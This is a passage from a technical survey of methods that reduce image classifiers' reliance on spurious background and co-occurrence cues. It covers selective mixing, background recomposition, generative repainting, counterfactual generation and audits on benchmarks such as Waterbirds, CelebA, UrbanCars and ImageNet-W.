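Blending itself helps on the yearbook portraits, where the task is to classify people as male or female and the test photographs come from later decades. It worked best when both images in a pair had the same label. Choosing such pairs doesn't change the label proportions, so resampling cannot explain the gain. Combining same-label blending with sampling the two labels equally often gave the best result.

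On the preprint titles, which fall into 172 categories, training on every kind of pair beat standard training, whether or not the pairs were blended. Blending random pairs also helped, and the gain from blending was roughly the same regardless of the effect of resampling. Teney and colleagues conclude that resampling explains some of the improvements reported for selective mixing, and that the effects of resampling and blending are largely independent.

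The control covers only the simplest form of selective mixing. Most of the Waterbirds and CivilComments experiments trained a linear classifier on fixed features from a pre-trained network, although a few runs that trained the whole network gave similar results. The five datasets did not include CelebA, so LISA's six-point lead over reweighting there remains untested. But reweighting combined with random pairs came within 1.3 points of LISA in Yao and colleagues' own experiments, so the choice of pairs probably added little beyond rebalancing.

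### When rebalancing does harm

Pairing examples with different labels makes the labels more equal in frequency, an effect that Teney and colleagues call "regression toward the mean". If a fraction pᵢ of the data belongs to class i and there are C classes, a partner belongs to class i with probability

(1 − pᵢ)/(C − 1).

With two classes, this is 1 − pᵢ, so each class makes up exactly half of the images used. With 172 categories, the partners are spread almost evenly, so the overall distribution moves about halfway towards equal frequencies.

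This should help if the test data are more balanced than the training data, as they are in all five datasets. In the hospital data, the larger class makes up 78.2% of the training examples and 66.5% of the test examples. The best methods drew examples from that class between 50% and 64% of the time. Rebalancing can go too far. Drawing all 172 preprint categories equally often gave very poor results because the test data were much less balanced than that. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the balance comes from the measure, worst-group accuracy, which counts a group of 56 images as much as a group of 3,498.

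Selective mixing should reduce accuracy if the test data are less balanced than the training data. Teney and colleagues tested this by reversing the yearbook data, training the networks on portraits from 1970–2010 and having them classify portraits from 1930–1970. As predicted, the methods that had improved accuracy in the original direction now reduced it.

The benefit of rebalancing therefore depends on where someone uses the model. If waterbirds on land are as rare there as they were in training, average accuracy is the relevant measure, and LISA reduced it by five points. Rebalancing is worthwhile when the rare groups become more common, or when mistakes on them matter more than other mistakes.

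### Mixing without group labels

LISA requires group labels, which are expensive to collect for a large set of images. Several methods guess the groups instead, usually from the order in which a network learns. They assume that it learns the spurious feature first, so the images it misclassifies early in training probably belong to a minority group.

*Just Mix Once* (Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea directly by training a network briefly, then blending each image it misclassifies with a correctly classified one that has the same label. The main comparison is with Just Train Twice (JTT), which finds the difficult images in the same way but repeats them instead of blending them. Blending raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 88.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.8% to 84.4% on CelebA, and made no difference on the language-inference dataset MNLI. The image results are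 the best of five runs, so gains of under two points are weak evidence that blending works better.

The gap was much larger when both methods used the true minority images instead of guesses. Blending reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, while JTT's repetition reached only 75.9% and 57.2%. Ordinary reweighting with true group labels scored 88.0% and 83.3% in Yao and colleagues' experiments, so JTT's low scores probably come from repeating the images too often, as Giannone and colleagues suggest. The gap is therefore weak evidence against the finding that resampling accounts for all of the improvement.

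*Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains two networks side by side. The loss for the first network gives extra weight to images it already classifies confidently, which makes it rely even more on the easy feature. The method then uses this network's prediction as a proxy for the spurious feature. For example, if the network classifies a bird as a waterbird, the method assumes that the background is water.

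The second network learns the actual task with a corrected loss. During training, the method adds ln P(y, a) to the network's score for each label y, where P(y, a) is the estimated share of images with that label and background a. On Waterbirds, landbirds are 62 times as common as waterbirds on land, so the correction raises the landbird score by ln 62, or about 4.1, relative to the waterbird score whenever the background is land. To classify a waterbird on land correctly in training, the network has to make up this difference using the bird itself. The correction is not applied at test time, so the background no longer gives either label an advantage.

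The same method replaces each presumed minority image with a blend of that image and a majority image with the same label, in which the minority image has at least half of the weight. On a set of face photographs where the task is to tell young from old, and only 0.5% of the training images go against the usual link between age and gender, Liu and colleagues tested the two parts separately:

| Training method | Minority-group accuracy |
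|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.9% |
| Blending only | 63.2% |
| Logit correction only | 66.5% |
| Both | 69.7% |

Blending added 6.3 points on its own and 3.2 on top of the correction. Resampling is unlikely to explain these gains, because the blends replace the minority images instead of repeating them. This is some of the better evidence that blending itself can help when minority images are very scarce.

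*UMIX* (2022) keeps the pairs random but changes their weights. It records how often the network misclassifies each example during training and gives more weight to those misclassified often. Reweighting, like GroupDRO, has little effect once a large network fits every training example. Blended images are new each time and have mixed labels, so their loss never falls to zero and the weights continue to affect training.

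*SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) replaces the group label with a measure of similarity. It trains an auxiliary network to place images with the same label close together, using a loss that strengthens the network's reliance on whatever it learns first. If that is the background, two images that it places close together probably have similar backgrounds. The method then mixes each image with either the least similar image with the same label or the most similar image with a different label. This partner usually belongs to a minority group. It has at least half of the weight in the blend, and the blend takes only the partner's label.

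Hwang and colleagues also compared SelecMix with LISA when both used the true spurious feature to choose pairs. On the same kind of face photographs, SelecMix scored 75.0% and LISA 65.2%. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that SelecMix gives more weight to minority images, and they did not test the same pairs without blending, so its lead may come partly from resampling.

It is also unclear whether the auxiliary network finds the right feature. A classifier trained on its representation of the faces recognised gender only 59.1% of the time, yet SelecMix still raised accuracy from 56.2% to 71.6% without group labels. Hwang and colleagues warn that SelecMix could increase a network's reliance on the spurious feature if that feature is not the easier one to learn. They tested it only on datasets constructed so that the spurious feature is easier to learn.

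The table compares the four methods by their stand-in for the group label and their worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Stand-in for the group label | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giannone and colleagues | Mistakes early in training | 88.5% | 84.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Prediction of a deliberately biased network | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| *UMIX* | Frequency of mistakes throughout training | 90.0% | 85.3% |
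| Hwang and colleagues | Similarity according to a biased network | Not tested | Not tested |

Some of these scores are close to the 91.4% and 88.9% that GroupDRO reached with true group labels. However, the first method still needs a small validation set with group labels to decide when to stop the first round of training. *UMIX* also reports results without such a set.

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, compare two datasets to look for the spurious feature. They train a classifier whose output predicts the label in the training data but has a different relationship to the label in a second dataset. A core feature would have the same relationship to the label in both, so the classifier should learn the spurious one. The second dataset needs a different mix of groups but no labels. When Han and Zou combined the groups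 inferred this way with LISA's mixing method, worst-group accuracy was almost as high as with true group labels.

### Rankings depend on the baselines

Newer methods have overtaken LISA on most of these benchmarks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents SCER, which leaves the images unaltered. SCER calculates the average internal representation of each group, then penalises the classifier for using directions that separate the backgrounds within a label and rewards it for using directions that separate the labels within a background. The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Park, Kim and colleagues report, including those on MetaShift, which uses photographs with natural backgrounds.

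| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% |
| Resampling | 77.7% | 87.4% | 85.6% |
| GroupDRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| PDE (2023), which enlarges the training set in stages | 90.3% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| ElRep (2025), which penalises large representations | 88.8% | 91.4% | 72.1% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 86.7% |

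LISA scores 2.5 points lower than SCER on Waterbirds and 5.1 points lower on CelebA. It also scores lower than simple resampling on CelebA and MetaShift, but 11 points higher on Waterbirds, where Teney and colleagues found no advantage over resampling.

Part of this conflict seems to come from differences in the baselines. GroupDRO scores 78.6% on Waterbirds here, compared with 90.6% in Yao and colleagues' paper and the 91.4% that Giannone and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both cite. The 12-point difference from Yao and colleagues' result is much larger than the gap between LISA and SCER. On CelebA, standard training scores 62.6% here and 47.8% in Yao and colleagues' experiments, so the same final accuracy would be a gain 14.8 points larger in the older paper.

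The scores also come from different experiments. Park and colleagues took most of the results for the older methods from a 2023 benchmark study, and the Waterbirds and CelebA results for PDE and ElRep from other papers. Their table omits last-layer retraining, for which Kirichenko and colleagues reported a Waterbirds score of 92.9%, higher than any in the table.

Teney and colleagues found similar discrepancies between papers that supposedly used the same method and data, including for resampling on Waterbirds. They also found unexplained constants in LISA's code, duplicated examples in another group's version of CivilComments, and a published baseline for hospital readmissions that did worse than always predicting the more common outcome. When they could not resolve these problems with the original researchers, they reran every baseline in one code base and made no direct comparisons with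 the best published scores.

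## Experiments that cut out objects and paste them on new backgrounds

Unlike selective mixing, recomposition can create minority images even when the training set contains none.

CutPaste, a name used loosely for recomposition, is properly a method for finding defects in products when only pictures of flawless ones are available. Chun-Liang Li and colleagues introduced it in 2021. The method cuts a patch out of an image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image to imitate a defect, and a network learns to tell the altered images from the originals. The network is supposed to detect the visible trace of the pasting, which is an unwanted side effect in work on spurious correlations. None of the experiments below uses this method.

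### Swapped backgrounds in ImageNet

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from the same class, from a random class or from the next class on their list. Classifiers trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, got 40–50% of the original images right, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a standard classifier name the background's class instead of the object's.

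Training on randomly swapped backgrounds raised accuracy by 17.3 points on test images with random backgrounds, and by 22.3 points on images with backgrounds taken from the next class. The classifier scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone, so it had mostly stopped using them. It was also less accurate than a standard classifier on the original images.

Part of the gain may come from the model getting used to pasted images. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) ran a standard classifier on the same test sets. It scored 82.0% on the original images, 71.0% on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class and 51.5% on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Accuracy fell 11 points even when the background still matched the object, so cutting and pasting probably accounts for about a third of the total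 drop.

### Taking the object away

Chang and colleagues edited images in two ways. An attribute edit replaces the background, for example with random noise or with the background's own pixels in shuffled order. The other edit removes the object, fills the hole and labels the result as not containing that object, for example "not a waterbird". If the classifier gives the old label a probability p on this second kind of image, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), which is 2.3 at p = 0.9 and 0.1 at p = 0.1. This penalty trains the classifier not to predict the object from the background alone.

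The table shows percentage accuracy on Waterbirds separately for test images where the bird matches its background and images where it does not.

| Training method | Matching background | Opposite background |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.4 | 76.1 |
| MixUp | 98.4 | 76.7 |
| Background replaced with noise | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Bird removed, hole filled with noise | 98.1 | 73.2 |
| Bird removed, hole filled by a generative network | 95.2 | 85.6 |
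| Background replaced with noise, and bird removed with a generated fill | 94.8 | 89.6 |

Removing the bird helped only with some fills. A patch of noise occurs only in images labelled "not a waterbird" or "not a landbird", so the classifier can reduce the penalty by recognising the noise, without learning to ignore the background. A natural-looking fill makes this harder. This can't be the whole explanation, because a plain grey patch is just as easy to recognise and still raised accuracy to 81.9%, though results varied widely between runs. On the ImageNet test with random backgrounds, filling the hole with copies of a piece of the background lowered accuracy from 51.5% to 46.5%.

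The outline of the hole can also reveal the object, since cutting out a bird leaves a bird-shaped patch. Chang and colleagues therefore removed whole rectangles in the ImageNet experiments.

The gains were much smaller on real photographs. In one test, the classifier had to recognise animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at locations it had not seen in training. Combining the two kinds of edit raised its score for separating the species from 70.2 to 72.3, though scores varied by more than a point between runs. Adding a penalty for relying on pixels outside the animal raised the score to 73.2.

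Chang and colleagues found that a classifier's focus on the object was a poor guide to its accuracy. They measured focus with maps of how much each pixel influenced the prediction. On Waterbirds, a strong version of the pixel penalty produced the best focus on the bird, but accuracy on opposite backgrounds fell to 72.4%, which is lower than with standard training.

### Balancing the traces

The spurious feature can also be another object. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, studied a network that detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without them. When they covered the people with grey boxes, the network changed its answer 63% of the time.

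The obvious remedy is to add these edited photographs to the training set, but every grey box would then appear in a picture with a racket. The network could learn that grey boxes mean rackets. The paper's method, SPIRE, adds and removes both kinds of object in proportions that prevent this. Suppose a training set of 200 images has the following composition:

| Content | Original images | After SPIRE |
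|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 |

SPIRE copies images that contain both a person and a racket, removing the person from 40 copies and the racket from another 40. It also copies images that contain neither, adding a racket to 40 copies and a person to another 40. People now appear equally often with and without rackets. Half of the images with a grey box contain a racket, so a model cannot use the box to predict whether there is a racket. The same is true of the pasted objects.

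SPIRE worked best on telling runways from streets, a task where the network relied on one strong shortcut, the presence of airplanes. On test photographs balanced so that airplanes were no help, average precision (a score that rewards ranking the right images first) rose from 48.9 to 83.2. On the original mix of photographs, it fell from 95.0 to 92.8. No small edit can turn a runway into a street, so SPIRE could not balance the grey boxes between the two classes, and the boxes predicted the label as well as the airplanes had. The network still did well on the test photographs, which contained no boxes, so it must have learned other features of runways too.

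The improvement was far smaller on the full COCO collection of everyday scenes. Plumb and colleagues checked about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the network's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. SPIRE raised the balanced score for these pairs from 46.2 to 47.3. Without further training, it also raised the score on a separate dataset of objects in unusual situations from 38.9 to 41.3. One of the 29 pairs, bird and sheep, was uncorrelated in the training data, so a list of correlations would have missed it.

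### Getting masks automatically

All these methods need a mask showing which pixels belong to the object, and drawing masks by hand is slow. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gets its masks from a normally trained network. It ranks the pixels by their influence on the network's prediction and hides the least influential ones first. The pixels still visible when the network's loss begins to rise steeply form the predictive part of the image.

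This part may be the object or the shortcut. On Waterbirds it was mostly the bird, which fits the earlier finding that standard training teaches a network the core features. The Dominoes dataset joins each photograph to a handwritten digit that predicts the label, and there the part was mostly the digit. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues try both assumptions and keep the one that gives better worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the validation data needs group labels. They then combine parts of images with different labels and retrain the network's last layer.

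Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 92.3% on Waterbirds and from 61.3% to 78.3% on MetaShift, which has cats and dogs in natural scenes. The method reached only 81.9% on CelebA, compared with 89.3% for LISA. One reason is that blond hair in CelebA is correlated with hair volume, and cutting out the hair doesn't separate colour from volume.

Large segmentation models can now supply masks for a whole dataset. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) used one to cut the objects out of nearly all of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, and another model to fill the holes. They pasted each object at a random position and size, and gradually returned to the original images during training. All seven networks they tested became more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, by 0.5 to 4.5 points.

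Most of that gain seems to come from variety rather than from breaking the link between object and background. A small vision transformer scored 79.1% after standard training, 80.7% when the new backgrounds came from the object's own class and 81.3% when they came from any class. So about three quarters of the improvement came while the backgrounds still predicted the label. Nauen and colleagues also divided each network's accuracy with any background by its accuracy with same-class backgrounds. This ratio rose from between 0.70 and 0.79 to about 1, so a mismatched background no longer lowered accuracy. But the test images were made by the same cut-and-paste procedure as the training images.

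Bransby and colleagues applied the idea to heart ultrasound in 2024 under the name BackMix. According to Roder and Schweighofer, BackMix combines the relevant part of each scan with the background of another scan chosen at random. It can fill any remaining gap with black pixels, which suits the structure of these images.

### AutoBackSwap

Roder and Schweighofer's own method, AutoBackSwap, finds the object with a small detector, because large segmentation models may handle specialised images badly.

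The detector divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and estimates how likely each square is to contain part of the object. Marking the 287 training images for the Waterbirds detector took one person a little over four hours. AutoBackSwap applies two thresholds to the detector's estimates. To cut out the bird, it keeps only squares with a fairly high estimate, so that the cutout includes little of the old background. To make the background, it removes every square that might contain some of the bird, because the network that fills the hole could otherwise complete a leftover wing into a new bird.

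During training, AutoBackSwap randomly resizes, rotates and shifts each bird before pasting it onto a filled background. The classifier, a ResNet-50, trains only on these recomposed images. Roder and Schweighofer trained it on all of Waterbirds and, separately, without the 240 minority images. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | With minority images | Without minority images |
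|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| MixUp, CutMix and colour jitter together | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

When minority images are available, AutoBackSwap is only 2.3 points better than last-layer retraining, which is much simpler. Without them, it leads the next-best method by 13.1 points. With a vision transformer as the classifier, the lead is larger, at 89.8% against 45.5%.

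Chang and colleagues' method did worse than AutoBackSwap, although it had exact outlines of every bird. A likely reason is that, unlike AutoBackSwap, it also trains on the original images. Once the minority images are removed, the background in those originals always matches the bird.

The experiment favours AutoBackSwap because the Waterbirds test images are themselves composites, made by nearly the same procedure as AutoBackSwap's training images. The task was also easier than it would be in practice, because Roder and Schweighofer chose the training settings for all methods with the minority images present, partly by worst-group accuracy. Someone who had no minority images could not do this.

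### When ordinary augmentation makes things worse

Combining MixUp, CutMix and colour jitter (random changes of colour) lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9% when there were no minority images, which Roder and Schweighofer had not expected. Validation accuracy was about the same with and without the combination, so they rule out that the network had simply learned too little. They suggest that the augmentations made the network rely more on the background, but they did not test this or try the three augmentations separately.

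Their guess is plausible for MixUp, because Chidambaram and Ge proved that it can favour a nearly constant background. But MixUp alone made almost no difference in Chang and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, which used a mild setting and included the minority images. Colour jitter could do damage by hiding differences in plumage.

The effect also depends on the network. With a vision transformer and no minority images, the combination lowered worst-group accuracy only from 21.4% to 19.4%, which is within the variation between runs. With minority images, the average was slightly higher than under standard training.

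### Dogs, vehicles and models that need no training

Spawrious (Lynch et al., 2023) is a benchmark of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. In its one-to-one tasks, 90% of each breed's training images have a background specific to that breed, and the other 10% have a background that all the breeds share. The test images pair the breeds with different backgrounds. In the many-to-many tasks, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds in training and the other two share another pair, and the test images swap the pairs. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

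| Method | One-to-one, easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.1 | 34.5 | 71.7 | 81.1 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| MixUp, CutMix and colour jitter | 31.6 | 11.3 | 25.9 | 50.9 | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| GroupDRO | 91.9 | 54.9 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 93.3 | 70.4 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 77.8 | 66.7 |
| AutoBackSwap | 88.9 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 64.3 |
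| CLIP, without further training | 79.6 | 90.3 | 79.6 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 79.9 |

AutoBackSwap has the best worst-group accuracy of the trained methods on four of the six tasks. Across worst-group and average accuracy together, it comes first in nine of twelve comparisons, including one tie. Several of its leads over Chang and colleagues' method are smaller than the variation between runs, and on the easiest task it does no better than standard training. Both methods beat GroupDRO by much more on the many-to-many tasks, where the classes share no background that would break the spurious correlation. The combination of ordinary augmentations does badly on all six tasks, so its failure is not limited to Waterbirds.

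CLIP beat every trained method on three of the tasks but reached only 31.5% on Waterbirds. Zaazou and Thomas measured 51.3%, probably because they used a different version of the model or different captions. SAM 3, a segmentation model, reached 38.0% on Waterbirds when Roder and Schweighofer used it to find both kinds of bird and chose the one that covered more of the image. They attribute the better results on Spawrious to the many pictures of dogs on the web, in which breeds are not closely tied to particular backgrounds. For common objects like dogs, a large existing model may make retraining unnecessary.

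Roder and Schweighofer also generated pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings, such as city streets and off-road tracks, and swapped the settings at test time. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 9.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the settings misled the classifier. Last-layer retraining reached 9.2%, AutoBackSwap 87.2% and Chang and colleagues' method 87.5%. AutoBackSwap reached 90.1% with full segmentation masks instead of its own detector.

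For both sets of generated pictures, SAM 3 produced the labels for the detector. Roder and Schweighofer used it to imitate manual labelling, and acknowledge that someone who already had masks for the whole dataset would not need the detector. These pictures are generated and the Waterbirds pictures are edited, so AutoBackSwap's results on ordinary photographs are still unknown.

### How good the masks and backgrounds must be

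Roder and Schweighofer varied one part of AutoBackSwap at a time on Waterbirds without minority images. Grids coarser than 16 by 16 squares (8 by 8 or 4 by 4) clearly lowered worst-group accuracy, while finer grids helped a little if there were enough labelled images.

They also trained the detector on deliberately biased labels. Worst-group accuracy hardly fell when a square counted as part of the bird if it contained even one pixel of it, but fell sharply when a square counted only if the bird filled it completely. Labels of the second kind teach the detector to cut off beaks and legs, which may be what distinguishes a gull from a woodpecker. They can also leave pieces of the old bird in the background, so that a landbird pasted there appears with parts of a waterbird but is still labeled "landbird".

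The quality of the filling mattered much less. Replacing the network that fills the holes with the average colour of the background, or with scrambled pixels from it, lowered worst-group accuracy by about two points. Plain grey and random noise did worst. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a poor fill could cancel the whole benefit. The results probably differ because every training image in AutoBackSwap has a filled background, so the fill doesn't help predict the label.

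The choice of backgrounds made little difference either. Drawing them evenly from land and water scenes gave 92.2%, and drawing them at random from all the training images gave 91.7%. In the second case about 77% of the backgrounds show land, but that share is the same for landbirds and waterbirds.

### Repainting the object

A generative model can also keep the background and change the object, which flips the label. *DDB* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to turn landbirds into waterbirds and the reverse. The method first learns an artificial word for the look of each class from 20 to 40 pictures of that class. A segmentation model then finds the bird in a photograph of the other class, and Stable Diffusion repaints that area using the new word. The result is a bird on the wrong background, without any pasting.

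Many of the edits fail, so two tests filter them. The normally trained classifier must give the old label a lower probability on the edited image than it gives that label on average for images of that class, and the repainted area must contribute enough to the new label. These tests rejected 924 of 2,412 edited Waterbirds images. They also rejected 299 of the 400 edits meant to turn dogs into cats, often because the dog was tiny or missing from the original picture. The filter may reject good edits that the classifier does not detect, because this classifier is the one that relies on shortcuts.

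| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| DDB without the filter | 91.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| DDB | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |

DDB did better than Decompose-and-Compose on CelebA, where it can change hair colour without changing the face, but its average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 87.3%. On Waterbirds, its 0.1-point lead over last-layer retraining means little, since its result varied between 89.9% and 93% depending on how many images were used to learn the artificial word. Those images came mostly from minority groups, so DDB does not fully solve the problem of missing minority images.

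The methods so far require someone to know roughly where the shortcut is, whereas counterfactual knowledge distillation searches for it. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) generate altered images that change a classifier's answer and have a person judge them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language.) If the classifier's answer changed but the correct answer did not, the alteration has exposed a shortcut. The classifier then trains on the images that expose shortcuts, with the correct labels. This requires no labels for the spurious feature, and the paper reports the largest gains when data are scarce and the spurious correlation is strong.

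Generating the images used to be slow. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, sped it up by editing the numerical representation that a large pre-trained model computes for an image and turning the result back into a picture. They tested this on synthetic images in which the brightness of a small square determined the label and the brightness of the background matched the label 98% of the time. Their method produced about 64 images per second and closed 82.6% of the gap between the classifier's original accuracy and 100%. The best older method closed 88.8% but needed about 50 seconds per image. The test favoured the new method because the pre-trained model had learned to measure exactly the four properties that varied in these images, including background brightness.

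A later version works on ordinary photographs. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) examined a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. They found that a central view down a receding railway track could change its prediction. A person marks only once whether each such feature is relevant or spurious, instead of judging every image. After one round of correction for the track, average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. The gain is small, but the classifier had few errors left to correct. This approach needs no mask and can change features that overlap in the image, which cutting and pasting cannot separate.

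### When the background is useful evidence

Xiao and colleagues estimated that standard classifiers needed the background to get about 35% of their ImageNet pictures right. The classifiers recognised these pictures in their original form but not after a random change of background. The figure is probably too high, because some of the errors must come from rough cutting or from a misleading new background. A background can also be real evidence when the object is small, blurred or partly hidden, as with the dogs that DDB could not repaint.

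Recomposition discards the evidence that a background gives about the object's class. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the best pair of edits raised accuracy by 13.5 points on birds with the opposite background and lowered it by 3.6 points on birds with the usual one. If 95% of the birds a model classifies in use are on their usual background, as in the Waterbirds training set, average accuracy falls by almost three points. The two effects balance when about 79% of the birds are on their usual background.

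Some spurious features, such as surface texture, are part of the object itself, so pasting the object onto a new background does not remove them. Roder and Schweighofer warn that a classifier that tolerates new backgrounds may not tolerate other changes. They also recommend checking the composites before using them in safety-critical work, because objects in implausible places could cause failures that their benchmarks do not reveal.

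## Audits of side effects

Most of the experiments so far measured only reliance on the spurious feature the augmentation was meant to remove. Audits use the same training methods but test for side effects, such as reliance on a different shortcut, lower accuracy on some classes, or false alarms.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a set of composite images with two labelled shortcuts, compared with one in Waterbirds. The model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each car appears against an urban or rural background, with a second object to its right, such as a stop sign or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Of the 8,000 images, 7,220 have two matching cues, 380 have only an unusual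 background, 380 have only an unusual object, and 20 have both.

The table shows percentage accuracy for a ResNet-50, averaged over six runs. The first column weights the groups as in training.

| Training method | Usual mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| MixUp | 98.3 | 85.7 | 89.0 | 36.5 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 51.6 | 91.8 | 10.1 |
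| Chang and colleagues' edits | 96.8 | 80.8 | 97.2 | 77.4 |
| GroupDRO, background labels only | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels only | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |

On UrbanCars, MixUp helped a little with both shortcuts, the background and the co-occurring object. CutMix made the network less sensitive to the object but far more sensitive to the background. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* attributes this to mixing labels by area, which favours large regions, as in Oh and Yun's analysis. The background fills at least 69% of each UrbanCars image.

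In Li and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, CutMix alone lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.9% to 47.4%, while MixUp and Cutout raised it by one or two points. CutMix may therefore be the main reason the combination of augmentations did so badly in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments. However, their ResNet-50 did worse on Waterbirds only when the training data lacked minority images, and Li and colleagues' training data included them.

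Li and colleagues also count Chang and colleagues' edits among the methods that strengthen the background shortcut, but the evidence for this is very weak. The drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds grew by only 0.7 points, which is about one picture in a test set of 500, and accuracy when both cues were unusual rose by 49 points.

### Lost help or heavier reliance

In the two GroupDRO rows, the network had labels for only one shortcut. It did better when that cue was unusual and worse when the other one was, the pattern that gave the study its name. Li and colleagues describe this as amplifying the second shortcut, but the network may not rely on it any more than before.

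Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains why with a linear model. A feature that matches the label with probability ρ adds ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) to the score of the correct label when it matches and subtracts the same amount when it does not. At ρ = 0.95 this is 2.9. Suppose the car itself is a weaker cue, right 90% of the time, which is worth 2.2. The prediction is correct if the total is above zero:

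| Test image | Both shortcuts in use | Object ignored | Both ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual background | 2.2 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.2 | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Unusual object | 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2 | 2.2 + 2.9 = 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Both unusual | 2.2 − 2.9 − 2.9 = −3.6 | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 | 2.2 |

The background's weight stays at 2.9 until the network ignores it. Pictures with an unusual background are misclassified in the middle column because the object no longer cancels out the misleading background. The worst-case score still improves, from −3.6 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups.

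GroupDRO's results fit this account, since accuracy on images where both cues were unusual rose whichever labels it used. CutMix's results do not fit it, since accuracy on these images fell from 28.4% to 10.1%. The network trained with CutMix must really have relied more on the background.

Alavi tested the prediction on new Waterbirds-style composites in which a watermark also matched the label 90% of the time. Swapping only the backgrounds in training lowered accuracy on birds with an unusual watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Editing both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The results with CLIP changed in the same directions. The losses were much larger in a cat-versus-dog task where four artificial marks, such as a coloured border, were stronger cues than the animals. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average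 when a helpful mark was removed and a misleading one remained.

### A watermark in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, but Li and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, typically the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. They made the test set ImageNet-W by laying a transparent watermark that repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" over every validation picture. A standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

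Versions of CLIP also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, and Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a huge web collection used to train some of these models. CLIP's overall accuracy fell by about four points, but the link between watermarks and cartons probably wasn't the cause, since the probability CLIP assigned to "carton" hardly rose on the average picture. The text may have obscured the objects instead.

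Li and colleagues then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with different augmentations. The table gives changes in percentage points, and smaller numbers are better throughout.

| Training | Overall loss from watermark | Carton gain from watermark | Loss from mismatched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.4 | 30 | 5.2 |
| MixUp | 24.9 | 34 | 5.6 |
| CutMix | 25.8 | 32 | 5.7 |
| Swapped backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 4.7 |
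| Random watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 5.3 |

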